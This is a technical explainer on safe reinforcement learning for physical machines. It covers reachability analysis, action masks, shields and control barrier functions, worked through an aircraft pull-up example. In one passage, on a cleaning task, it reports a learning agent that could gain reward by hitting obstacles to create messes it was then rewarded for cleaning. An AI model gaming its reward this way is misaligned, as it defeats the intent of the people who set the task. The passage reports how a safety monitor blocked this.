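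Stopping early is dangerous because the surviving set still includes states from which recovery is impossible. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009), which applies the same mathematics to natural resources, also describes how to approach the recoverable set from the inside. Any set of permitted states that the system can always stay within is part of the recoverable set, though it may be much smaller. In the example, the 14 states with speed 0 or 1 form such a set, because the aircraft can level off at once from any of them. Using only those 14 would give up ten usable states but require no passes, which may be a reasonable trade-off for a learning agent's first flight.

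*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) applies the deletion to state-action pairs. It removes each pair that leads out of the surviving states, then each state that has no pairs left. The result is the set of surviving states and the actions permitted in each. At height 3 and speed 3, for instance, the only permitted action is to slow down. The same kind of pruning works on larger grids, such as the one with roughly 10,000 states used for a simulated hypersonic vehicle in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026).

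### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

On a real aircraft, height and speed vary continuously, so there is no finite list of states to delete from. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead assigns a number to every state. The designer first chooses a function ℓ(x) that measures how far state x is from breaking a limit. It is positive inside the limits, zero on the boundary and negative outside. With several limits, ℓ is the smallest of the separate margins. These have different units, so the designer must scale them, but rescaling a margin by a positive factor doesn't change its sign.

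The value function W(x) is the smallest margin that the machine will ever have, starting from x and using the best possible control:

W(x) = max over all controls of [min over all future times of ℓ].

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because there may be no single best control.) The recoverable set is the set of states where W(x) ≥ 0, because from those states, and no others, some control keeps the machine within its limits forever.

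The minimum over time matters because a machine can break a limit and return. An aircraft that dips below its altitude floor and climbs again ends above the floor, but it has still broken the limit. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the backward reachable set, the states from which the machine can end up in a forbidden region at one particular time, from the backward reachable tube, the states from which it can be in that region at any moment up to that time. Safety analysis needs the tube because it includes states that lead to a temporary violation.

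For the aircraft above its floor, ℓ is simply the height h. The best control is the hardest pull-up, and the lowest point of that manoeuvre gives

W = h − v²/(2a).

At a descent speed of 20 m/s, W is 20 metres at a height of 60 metres and −1 metre at 39 metres. A controller can also use W to calculate how quickly each action uses up the margin. If the aircraft accelerates upward at u, W changes at the rate −v + (v/a)u. With u = a the rate is zero, so the hardest pull-up preserves the margin. With u = 0 the rate is −20 m/s, so an aircraft at 60 metres can continue its descent at constant speed for exactly one second before it must pull up with u = a.

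Most machines have no such formula, so engineers compute W numerically, working backwards in time. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give the step-by-step version. Leaving disturbances aside for the moment, and writing f(x,u) for the next state, it is

W₀(x) = ℓ(x),  Wₖ(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of Wₖ₋₁(f(x,u))},

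where k is the number of steps still to come. On the grid, the state with height 2 and speed 3 starts with W₀ = 2. With one step to come, its value is 0, because the aircraft can just reach height 0. With two steps to come it is −1. The value becomes negative at k = 2, which is why pass two deletes the state. In general, pass k deletes the states whose value first becomes negative at k.

*Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) proves that its algorithm yields the viability kernel if it starts from a set that is too large and converges. If the algorithm is stopped before it converges, a state with a positive value may still be unsafe.

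### The disturbance as an opponent

So far the aircraft has moved exactly as the controller intended. With wind it may not, and the usual way to handle this is to assume the worst possible disturbance. Bansal and colleagues describe the calculation as a game in which one player chooses the control to try to keep the machine out of the forbidden region, and the other chooses the disturbance to try to push it in. In their example, two aircraft must stay five miles apart. One player controls the first aircraft, and the second aircraft's movements count as the disturbance. In the step-by-step formula, the maximum over u becomes a maximum over u of the minimum over d, where d is the disturbance.

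This order lets the opponent respond to the control at every instant, but not anticipate it, because the opponent must respond to two controls in the same way until they differ. Wind does not react to a pilot like this. Bansal and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that one of the possible winds will happen to be the worst for whatever control the pilot has chosen. A guarantee that holds against the informed opponent also holds for that wind.

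This caution increases the height the aircraft needs for the pull-up. If a downdraft can accelerate the aircraft downwards by up to 1 m/s², the acceleration available for stopping the descent falls from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s², and the aircraft needs 50 metres instead of 40. If the downdraft can reach 4 m/s², the aircraft needs 200 metres. Above 5 m/s², no height is enough. A real downdraft that strong would eventually end, but the opponent can sustain it indefinitely unless the designer limits its duration.

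### Bounding models

The next state may be uncertain because of wind, or because the designer is unsure of the aircraft's mass or of how strongly its control surfaces act. A bounding model accounts for this by predicting a range of next states, which is guaranteed to contain the true one if the model's assumptions hold. Mannucci and colleagues build theirs with interval analysis. They give each uncertain quantity a lowest and a highest value, then calculate the lowest and highest rate of change that these allow for each part of the state. Feng and colleagues treat uncertainty such as unmodelled friction as part of the disturbance, so the opponent chooses it along with the wind.

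With a bounding model, the deletion rule becomes stricter. A state is kept only if it has an action for which every next state the model predicts is also kept. Suppose that in the grid example a downdraft may lower the aircraft by one extra unit at any step. The aircraft can level off but cannot climb, so in the worst case it loses at least one unit of height per step. Each pass deletes the lowest remaining states, and after seven passes none are left. The recoverable set is then empty, although every state in the grid satisfies the limits. The designer has to establish that the downdraft is weaker or briefer than assumed, or give the aircraft a way to climb.

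Mannucci and colleagues observe that predicted trajectories "bloat in time as uncertainties accumulate." If the designer knows only that a pull-up produces an acceleration between 4 and 6 m/s², then after t seconds the predicted speeds differ by up to 2t metres per second and the predicted heights by up to t² metres. The range of heights is 1 metre wide after one second and 16 metres wide after four. It widens faster each second because the range of speeds is also growing.

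A controller that follows a fixed sequence of actions has to keep this whole widening range inside the limits. If it instead measures the state at every step, each measurement narrows the range again and the controller can adjust its next action. For example, if the aircraft has to stay below a ceiling as well as above a floor, the controller can ease the pull-up when the wings deliver 6 m/s². Both the game and the deletion rule assume this feedback, since they allow a new choice of action in every state. The minimum height at 20 m/s is still 50 metres, because the pull-up may be the weakest possible.

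Dividing the state space into cells adds uncertainty. Mannucci and colleagues treat each cell as a single state, so a move to another cell that is possible from any part of a cell counts as possible from all of it. If the cells are 10 metres high and the aircraft falls 2 metres per step, it can reach the next cell in one step from near the bottom of a cell. The model therefore includes a possible fall of one cell per step, or 50 metres in five steps, while the real aircraft falls 10. Smaller cells reduce this error but increase the number of cells, so Mannucci and colleagues choose the cell size and step length together.

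A tighter bound enlarges the recoverable set, giving the agent more room to explore. Bansal and colleagues describe a system that exploits this by starting with approximate knowledge of the dynamics and revising the safety analysis as data come in. The learning algorithm can act freely until it reaches the edge of the computed safe set or new observations suggest that the model is wrong. Using this system, a real quadrotor learned by reinforcement learning without crashing, even though the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. In one flight, it also retreated from a strong disturbance that the experimenters introduced. The guarantee still depends on the bound being correct.

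### The cost of more variables

The main obstacle to these calculations is the number of variables in the state. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and three need a million. Six need a trillion, or about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per point. A rigid aircraft has twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. That makes 10²⁴ points, which no computer can store.

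A coarser grid saves memory but can introduce errors, including classifying unsafe states as safe. In the earlier grid example, an aircraft that descends at 3 units per second and slows by 1 unit per second every second falls 3 units before it stops, because each reduction in speed takes effect at the start of a step. A real aircraft with the same initial speed and deceleration would fall 4.5 units. Four of the 24 surviving states would lead a real aircraft with this deceleration through the floor.

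Researchers have described this error differently for the standard algorithm by Saint-Pierre. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes a result that approaches the true set from the outside and generally includes some points that don't belong to it. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) cites technical conditions under which the result lies inside the true set. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that at a finite resolution the result may neither contain the true set nor lie inside it, and may classify unsafe states as safe. The paper's own method overestimates the set of unsafe states at every resolution. This seems the right property to require for a hard limit, because convergence to the true set as the grid becomes infinitely fine doesn't guarantee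 safety on the finite grid used in practice.

Splitting the problem also saves memory. Bansal and colleagues report exact results for a quadrotor with ten variables, whose equations separate into smaller groups that can share variables and controls. Where the equations don't separate, the designer can treat some variables as disturbances. In the pull-up example, this would mean dropping airspeed from the state and assuming the weakest pull-up available at any permitted speed. The resulting set is safe but smaller than it needs to be.

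Training a neural network to approximate W avoids the grid. Feng and colleagues tested their method on problems with up to 80 variables and used it to keep a radio-controlled car from colliding. They train backwards from the final moment in short stretches of time, freezing the result for each stretch and using it as the starting point for the preceding one. An error in a later stretch can therefore spread to all the earlier ones. To limit this, they compare the network's values with simulated runs and give extra weight to states that have safe values but fail in simulation. This should make such mistakes rarer, but it cannot rule them out.

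A network's errors matter most near W = 0, where a small error can make an unrecoverable state look safe. Some methods can bound the error, but according to *ConDR* (2026) they enlarge the unsafe region by the size of the worst error found, so a large error in one place restricts the agent everywhere. *ConDR* instead trains the network towards a solution that overestimates the unsafe region from the outset. Wang and colleagues recommend numerical Hamilton-Jacobi methods when there are few variables and the equations are known, because these methods come closest to the largest safe set. When there are many variables, they prefer learned methods, which need less manual tuning. An aircraft designer who wants a hard guarantee will probably have to simplify the model of the aircraft enough to use a numerical method.

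### Landing without an engine

*Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) does this for a fixed-wing aircraft whose engine fails close to the ground. The model has three variables: airspeed, flight path angle, and height up to 36 metres. The only control is the angle of attack, and the model treats disturbances such as wind as an opponent's choices.

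Without thrust, the aircraft cannot stay in the air indefinitely, so the recoverable set needs a different definition. Mballo and colleagues calculate a reach-avoid set, which contains the states from which the aircraft can reach a safe touchdown without breaking a limit on the way. A safe touchdown means an airspeed of 66 to 79 m/s and a vertical speed of at most 0.91 m/s.

They also combine a hard limit on airspeed with a soft one. The aircraft must never leave the range from 61 to 84 m/s, which reflects stall and structural limits. Within that range, it may leave the normal range of 66 to 79 m/s, but this incurs a cost that rises with the distance from the normal range, up to almost 1 per second, and the total must not exceed a budget. They track the remaining budget as a fourth variable and solve the problem on a grid, working backwards until the result stops changing, after about 10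 seconds of simulated flight.

With a budget of 5, Mballo and colleagues looked for the mildest cost function under which at most 35% of the region outside the normal range belonged to the landing envelope. With that function, the greatest height from which the model guarantees a safe landing is 33.46 metres. This figure would be less precise for a real aircraft, because the model treats the aircraft as a point whose angle of attack can change instantly, while a real aircraft takes time to rotate. They name more detailed models as future work, and note that grid methods handle the extra variables poorly.

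They found that at a height of 30 metres, for all three cost functions they plotted, every state from which the aircraft can land safely has an airspeed outside the normal range. If the designer had made the normal range a hard limit, the model could not guarantee a safe landing from any state at that height. Adding a safety margin to a limit removes states from the recoverable set, and those may be the states the aircraft needs in an emergency.

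## Removing unsafe actions from a finite list

When an agent chooses from a finite list of actions, designers can protect it by removing unsafe actions from the list. An action mask records which actions the agent may choose in the current state. Once the designer has found the recoverable set, for example by deletion, the mask allows an action only if every state it can lead to is in that set.

In the grid of heights and descent speeds, an aircraft at height 5 and speed 2 can slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. Slowing takes it to height 4 at speed 1, and holding takes it to height 3 at speed 2, both of which are recoverable. Accelerating takes it to height 2 at speed 3, which is not recoverable, so the mask removes that action. At height 6 and speed 2, accelerating takes the aircraft to height 3 at speed 3, from which it can just recover, so the mask keeps all three actions.

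| Height, at speed 2 | Slow down | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| 3 to 5 | permitted | permitted | removed |
| 1 to 2 | permitted | removed | removed |

Of the 72 state-action pairs in the 24 recoverable states, 54 remain permitted. In each state, the agent may use any rule to choose among the permitted actions, including choosing at random. An ε-greedy agent draws its random actions from the permitted list, so they cannot take the aircraft below the floor if the model is right.

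### From a safety statement to a permitted list

A shield is a safety filter that an algorithm computes from a model and a formal statement of the limits. Bloem and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015 for software and hardware in general. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to learning agents, and a shorter version appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018.

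Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn how to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Alshiekh and colleagues write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The rules on the water level are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). One of the two rules on the valve is

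G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. An inequality on the current level and valve setting cannot express this rule, because it depends on when the valve last moved. The algorithm therefore translates the rules into an automaton, a machine whose state records as much of the past as the rules require, and six states are enough for the valve.

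The model contains only bounds on the flow of water, which leaves at 0 to 1 litre per second and enters at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. It contains no probabilities and nothing about energy. Dividing the level into 100 bands of one litre gives 600 combinations of level and valve history. Two special states, one for a broken rule and one for behaviour that the model excludes, bring the total to 602.

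As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the algorithm treats this combined model as a game against the environment. At each turn the environment chooses any water level that the model allows, and the controller then chooses a valve setting. The shield permits the actions that are certain to keep the tank in its recoverable set. It forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. In that time 6 litres could flow in while nothing flows out, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to its limit.

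Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It removes an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, the action would create a risk of violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The shield therefore removes more actions when the model is vague. If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, because in the game used to compute the shield, the controller wins whenever the environment does something the model excludes.

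### Before the choice or after it

A pre-shield gives the agent the permitted list before it chooses. If the agent's policy assigns a probability to each action, the mask sets the forbidden ones to zero and rescales the rest. At height 5 and speed 2, an agent that would slow down with probability 20%, hold with 30% and accelerate with 50% instead slows down with 40% and holds with 60%. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list that can change at every step.

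A post-shield lets the agent choose from the full list, then checks the choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. It works with any agent, even one that has finished learning and can't be modified. But someone has to decide how to choose the replacement. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes three options: a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking, from which the shield takes the first safe action. If the agent ranks accelerating first and holding second, and only holding is safe, the aircraft holds. Replacing actions also complicates learning, because the machine carries out a different action from the one the agent proposed.

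Alshiekh and colleagues tested post-shields in simulation. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in sequence without hitting a wall. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded agent tended to learn faster. In a larger grid with a moving obstacle, the agent that ranked three actions and was not penalised for corrections found the best route, while the agents that proposed a single action or were penalised ended up with worse ones.

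A simulated car controlled by a neural network never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of the run. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found the best policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time. In a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode on.

These results seem to conflict with As and colleagues' warning that a filter can make exploration arbitrarily bad. The difference is probably due to the tasks, which suited shielding. The robot's shield came from a precise model of the grid, and crashing never helped any of the agents, so the shield mostly removed actions they would have had to learn to avoid anyway. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs an approximate model. They argue that this need is unavoidable wherever an action's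 safety depends on the state, which seems right for any guarantee that has to hold from the first trial.

### Actions that carry some risk

A strict shield removes every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. This can leave the agent with almost no actions to choose from. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Markov decision processes), Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested such a shield in a corridor of 15 squares with a slippery floor and a pit. The shield permitted only 2% of the choices made by an agent that had learned to pursue reward and disregard safety.

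*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced a milder version, which calculates how likely each action is to end in a violation. Agents that used it in Pac-Man and in a service-robot task needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · m(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′ in the remaining steps. The designer sets a threshold δ, and the shield permits the actions whose risk is at most δ.

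Suppose that in the height-and-speed grid a downdraft lowers the aircraft by one extra unit with probability 0.1 at each step, and that the designer looks three steps ahead. At height 5 and speed 2, slowing down has no risk. Holding has a risk of 0.1%, because only three downdrafts in a row would take the aircraft through the floor. Accelerating has a risk of 100%. A threshold of 1% therefore removes only acceleration, while a threshold of 0.05% also removes holding. The number of steps also matters, because the calculated risk of accelerating falls to 19% if the designer looks two steps ahead and to zero if the designer looks only one step ahead.

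In some states no action meets the threshold. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then permits the least risky actions, so the risk of even a single action can exceed δ.

The TempestPy toolkit calculates the risk of each action in each state once, before training. At each step, it translates the agent's observation into a state of the model and returns the mask as a list of true and false values. Its developers compared shielded and unshielded agents in two grid worlds, averaging five runs for each setting.

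In the first, the agent crossed slippery tiles next to lava. Shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept falling in throughout training, so its reward alone would have given a misleading picture of its safety.

In the second, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. In the model, the opponent always made the worst possible moves for the agent, and the threshold was zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low.

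The toolkit generates the model from the same definition as the grid world, so the two are guaranteed to match. The comparison is therefore a fair test of masking, but not of modelling a real machine, which is harder.

### Limits on each step and limits on the total

The risk formula assumes that after the current action the agent will behave as safely as possible. But the agent may take another risk at the next step, and the shield evaluates each action separately. Heck and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of three states. In each of the first two, the agent can either take a gamble with a 10% chance of failure or move on without risk. In the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable. An agent that gambles once has a total risk of 19%. A threshold of 20% per action therefore permits either gamble, but an agent that takes both has a total risk of 27.1%. The excess grows with the length of the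 task.

A shield could instead limit the total risk, but Heck and colleagues prove that no such shield can both enforce the limit and avoid interfering with policies that respect it, the two properties that make strict shields attractive. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the total risk may not exceed 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both is not. When the agent chooses the fatal action in the left room, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the policy that is fatal only in the left room. If it permits the action, it must block the fatal action in the right room, which interferes with the policy that is fatal only there.

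The same conflict can arise for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. It disappears with a limit of zero because both fatal actions are forbidden anyway. The strict shield is therefore the better starting point for limits that must never be broken, provided the designer can bound disturbances such as gusts.

Where some risk is unavoidable, Heck and colleagues propose a shield that starts strict and becomes more permissive. After each episode, it checks the choices the agent proposed and permits a new one only if the riskiest policy it would then allow still keeps the total risk within the limit. Additions must wait until the episode ends because a shield that changes at every step can allow unsafe policies.

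They compared this shield with one that limits only the extra risk of each action. In a model of a battery-powered device, an agent that ignored safety had a 47.9% chance of reaching a forbidden state. With total risk limited to 1%, the per-action shield did not change that chance. The growing shield reduced it to about 1% and permitted 79% of the agent's choices, compared with 77% for the strict shield. The difference was larger in a drone-delivery model with a 20% limit, where the growing shield permitted 54% of choices and the strict shield permitted 21%.

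### Whole courses of action

A designer may have rules about single steps but no model from which to calculate what follows them. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, let the agent learn the missing part. Their agent chooses between options, which are courses of action that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. A set of logical rules gives the probability that each single step is safe. A second learner, the safety critic, estimates the probability that the whole option is safe. After each step it moves its estimate towards

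P(safe | s, a) · [β + (1 − β) · Ŝ(s′)],

where β is the probability that the option ends at the next state s′ and Ŝ(s′) is the current estimate for the rest of the option. If the step is 99% safe, the option continues and the rest is 90% safe, the target is 89.1%.

The shield then multiplies the probability of choosing each option by its estimated safety and rescales the results so that they sum to one. This makes unsafe options less likely without ruling them out. If an agent is equally likely to choose either of two options, with estimated safety of 90% and 10%, the shielded agent still chooses the second one time in ten.

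Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city. On one map, the vehicle repeated its previous action with probability 0.3 at each step, so it could not reliably stop or turn just before reaching a pedestrian. Compared with a shield that evaluated one step at a time, the new method reduced violations by 75% when the critic learned during training, and by 98% when it had learned beforehand. On a larger map, the agents with the single-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal.

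Training the critic in advance requires data, and collecting the data on a real machine would itself be exploration. The method is therefore useful where no model exists and some violations are tolerable. A designer who knows an aircraft's limits and dynamics would give up a safety guarantee by using this method.

### Agents that learn from images

The shields described so far receive the state as exact symbols, such as a height and a speed, but a camera supplies only pixels. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) train the agent on the whole image and use an object detector to extract the positions of the few objects that matter for safety. A monitor uses those positions to check each proposed action, and if the action is unsafe, the system picks a safe one at random.

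The monitor is a formula that a theorem prover has verified for every state, so it needs no table. For a robot approaching an obstacle at speed v, the formula permits an acceleration a if

d − ε > [v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)] / (2B).

Here d is the measured distance, ε a margin for errors in the detected positions, B the robot's braking deceleration and T the longest time until its next decision. The right-hand side is the distance the robot covers if it accelerates at a for time T and then brakes as hard as it can. If it brakes at once, a is −B and the expression reduces to v²/(2B), as it did for the pull-up above the floor. At 10 m/s, with B = 5 m/s², T = 0.1 s and ε = 1 m, the robot may accelerate at 2 m/s² only if the obstacle is more than 12.4 metres away. It may coast if the obstacle is more than 12 metres away, and otherwise it must brake.

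Hunt and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe during learning if the detector's error never exceeds its bound, the model of the motion is correct, and every state the agent reaches through safe actions offers at least one more safe action. The last condition means the monitor must keep the agent inside a recoverable set.

They compared agents with and without the monitor in four simple simulated environments. The table gives the median over at least four runs.

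| Environment | Unsafe actions in training, without monitor | With monitor | Final reward, without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting some objects and avoiding others | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle created new messes that the agent was rewarded for cleaning up, so it could earn more reward by breaking the safety rule. The monitor blocked this without any change to the reward. The images in all four environments were simple, and Hunt and colleagues trained the detector by pasting one picture of each object onto a background. A bound on the detector's error would be much harder to justify for a camera flying through cloud.

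### How many states are too many

A shield needs a model only of what matters for safety, which partly answers the usual objection that the number of states grows too fast with the number of variables. The water tank's model, for example, leaves out energy. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that parts of the state irrelevant to the safety rules do not affect how much computation a shield requires. On a desktop computer, they computed the tank's shield in less than a second, the robot's and the car's in about two seconds, and Pac-Man's in less than seven.

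Heck and colleagues tested their shields on problems with up to 87,000 states. Even at that size, the calculation before the run took less than a second. On one processor core, their prototype then checked about 2,200 choices a second with the strict shield and 900 with the growing one, including simulation time. These checks would barely delay an agent that makes ten decisions a second. None of the shields needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

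These figures rebut the objection only for small models. A model with 87,000 states can distinguish 44 values for each of three variables, but fewer than three values for each of the twelve variables needed to describe a rigid aircraft. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that their toolkit, which stores every state separately, is restricted to small state spaces.

Designers can avoid the full table in other ways. Heck and colleagues mention online shielding, which checks only the actions available now and looks a limited number of steps ahead. This saves storage, but the lookahead must cover the whole recovery. A verified formula like that of Hunt and colleagues covers infinitely many states at once, if designers can find one for their machine. Table methods can easily handle a shield for an aircraft's height, descent rate and airspeed, but not one for the complete aircraft.

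The list of actions can also grow too long. In steps of one degree per second, the F-16 agent's pitch-rate command would have 51 values, which a mask can handle easily. Three such commands at once would give 132,651 combinations in every state, and with coarser steps the agent could not make the small corrections that flying requires.

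## Changing a continuous command as little as safety allows

An elevator angle or a thrust setting can take any value in its range, so there is no list from which a mask could remove the unsafe ones. A filter for such controls works out which commands are safe in the current state. If the agent's proposal is not among them, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that is. Let u* be the command the agent proposes and u the command that reaches the machine. At every step the filter solves

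minimize ‖u − u*‖²  subject to a safety inequality on u,

where ‖u − u*‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the separate controls. If u* is already safe, the solution is u* itself.

With one control, the filter is a clamp. If safety requires an upward acceleration of at least 2.5 m/s² and the agent proposes 1, the aircraft gets 2.5. With two controls and a linear inequality, the safe commands lie on one side of a straight line, and the filter moves an unsafe proposal perpendicularly onto that line. Finding the closest safe command in this way is a quadratic program with at most one solution, which a computer can find quickly if it exists.

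Which safe command is "nearest" depends on the units. Measuring thrust in newtons instead of kilonewtons makes the same change in thrust count a million times more, so the filter would correct almost everything with the elevator instead of the throttle. The designer therefore has to weight the controls deliberately. The smallest change to the command also isn't necessarily the one that interferes least with the task, as *FAITH* (2026) points out. If an obstacle blocks a drone's path, the smallest safe change may be to brake in front of it, even though a larger change of course would take the drone past the obstacle.

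### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

To obtain the safety inequality, the designer chooses a function B(x) that is zero or positive in a set of safe states and negative outside it. The state leaves the set only if B falls below zero. It would be enough to forbid B to fall when it is exactly zero, a result that Autenrieb traces to a 1942 theorem by Nagumo. But a filter that acted only at that point would let the agent approach at full speed and then correct it abruptly. A control barrier function also restricts the agent further inside the set, through the condition

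dB/dt ≥ −κB,

where κ is a positive constant. A large margin may shrink quickly and a small one only slowly. At B = 0 it may not shrink at all.

To see why this keeps the state in the set, multiply B by e^(κt). The rate of change of the product is e^(κt)(dB/dt + κB), which the condition makes zero or positive. The product therefore never falls below its starting value B(0), so

B(t) ≥ B(0)e^(−κt).

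If B starts at zero or above, it never falls below zero. With κ = 0.5 per second, a margin of 40 metres is still at least 14.7 metres after two seconds.

For the aircraft above its floor, a suitable function is B = h − v²/(2a), the height that would remain after the hardest possible pull-up. Let u be the upward acceleration. The height falls at rate v and the descent speed falls at rate u, so dB/dt = −v + (v/a)u. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

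u ≥ a(1 − κB/v).

The table shows the smallest acceleration the filter permits at a descent speed of 20 m/s, with a = 5 m/s². Negative numbers mean the agent may accelerate downwards.

| Height | Margin B | Smallest u, κ = 0.5 | Smallest u, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 m/s² | −5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | 3.75 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

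Suppose the aircraft is descending at 20 m/s and the agent proposes u = 0, which would keep that speed constant. With κ = 0.5, the filter leaves the proposal unchanged at 80 metres, raises it to 2.5 m/s² at 60 metres, and raises it to the full 5 m/s² at 40 metres. An aircraft that starts at 80 metres is descending more slowly than 20 m/s by the time it reaches 40 metres, because the filter has already slowed it down. If the agent keeps proposing zero, the correction rises to just under 4 m/s², then shrinks as the aircraft levels out, and the aircraft approaches the floor without reaching it.

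The designer has to choose κ. At 20 m/s, the filter starts to correct a proposal of zero at a height of 40 + 20/κ metres, which is 240 metres for κ = 0.1 and 44 metres for κ = 5. A large κ gives the agent more room to explore but leaves less time to compensate for a delay or a model error.

The derivation assumes the filter acts continuously, but a computer issues commands in steps. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* gives a version of the condition for this case, which compares successive states. In the sign convention used here, the next value of B must be at least (1 − η) times the present one, with η between 0 and 1. At η = 1, the next state only has to lie in the safe set, which is the rule behind an action mask. Smaller values of η limit the state to a more gradual approach to the boundary.

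### Finding a function that works

A valid barrier function is easy to use. The main challenge, according to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is constructing one whose safe set the machine can stay inside with the limited commands available.

Using the limit itself, B = h, doesn't work because the command u does not appear in dB/dt = −v. At 20 m/s with κ = 0.5, every command satisfies the condition at 60 metres and none does at 39 metres. Acceleration affects height only through speed, so the filter has to account for speed before the height becomes critical.

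A standard remedy, which Autenrieb takes from Xiao and Belta, is to apply the condition twice. The designer defines a second function, B₁ = dB/dt + γ₁B, which here equals γ₁h − v, and requires dB₁/dt ≥ −γ₂B₁. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ play the part of κ. Now the command appears:

u ≥ (γ₁ + γ₂)v − γ₁γ₂h.

This recipe works for many machines, but it does not account for how hard the aircraft can pull up. At the edge of the new safe set, where B₁ = 0, the filter requires an acceleration of γ₁v. With γ₁ = 0.5 and a descent at 20 m/s, that is 10 m/s², twice what the aircraft can deliver. With γ₁ = 0.25 it is 5 m/s², so the filter works for any descent up to 20 m/s. But at 20 m/s the safe set then starts at 80 metres, although the aircraft could recover from 40.

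The function h − v²/(2a) works better because it subtracts the height lost during the hardest pull-up. It equals the value function W from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which is the smallest future margin under the best control. A designer who has computed W numerically can therefore use it as a barrier function wherever it is smooth. It takes less computation to fix one trusted policy and find the smallest future margin under that policy. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026) describes policy neural control barrier functions, which are learned from the value function of such a policy. The resulting safe set is smaller if the policy is not the best one for recovery.

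Other researchers build the barrier from a simplified model of the machine, or train a neural network to represent the barrier. A trained network is only a candidate until someone verifies the condition over the whole safe set. The review describes a framework by Zhao and colleagues that adds this verification to the learning but requires considerable computation.

### When no available command is enough

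Two definitions of a control barrier function are in use, and they differ in how they treat actuator limits, which matter on a real machine. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* requires that in every safe state some command within the actuators' limits satisfies the condition. Autenrieb's definition allows commands of any size, and the limits are added later as constraints in the quadratic program. The height barrier with γ₁ = 0.5 satisfies only Autenrieb's definition.

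Even a barrier that meets the stricter definition can fail if the designer has the actuator limits wrong. Suppose the designer sets a = 5 m/s² in the filter, but the aircraft is flying slowly and can decelerate at only 4 m/s². At 45 metres and 20 m/s, B is still 5 metres, and with κ = 0.5 the filter requires a deceleration of about 4.4 m/s². No available command satisfies the inequality, so the quadratic program has no solution. The aircraft already can't stop in time, because at 4 m/s² it needs 50 metres.

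Limits can also conflict. Close to the ground, the height barrier may require more lift while the barrier on angle of attack forbids raising the nose further. Although each barrier is valid alone, no command then satisfies both. The designer can prevent this by calculating *a* from the lift available below the stall, so that the height barrier never requires a pull-up that the angle-of-attack barrier would block.

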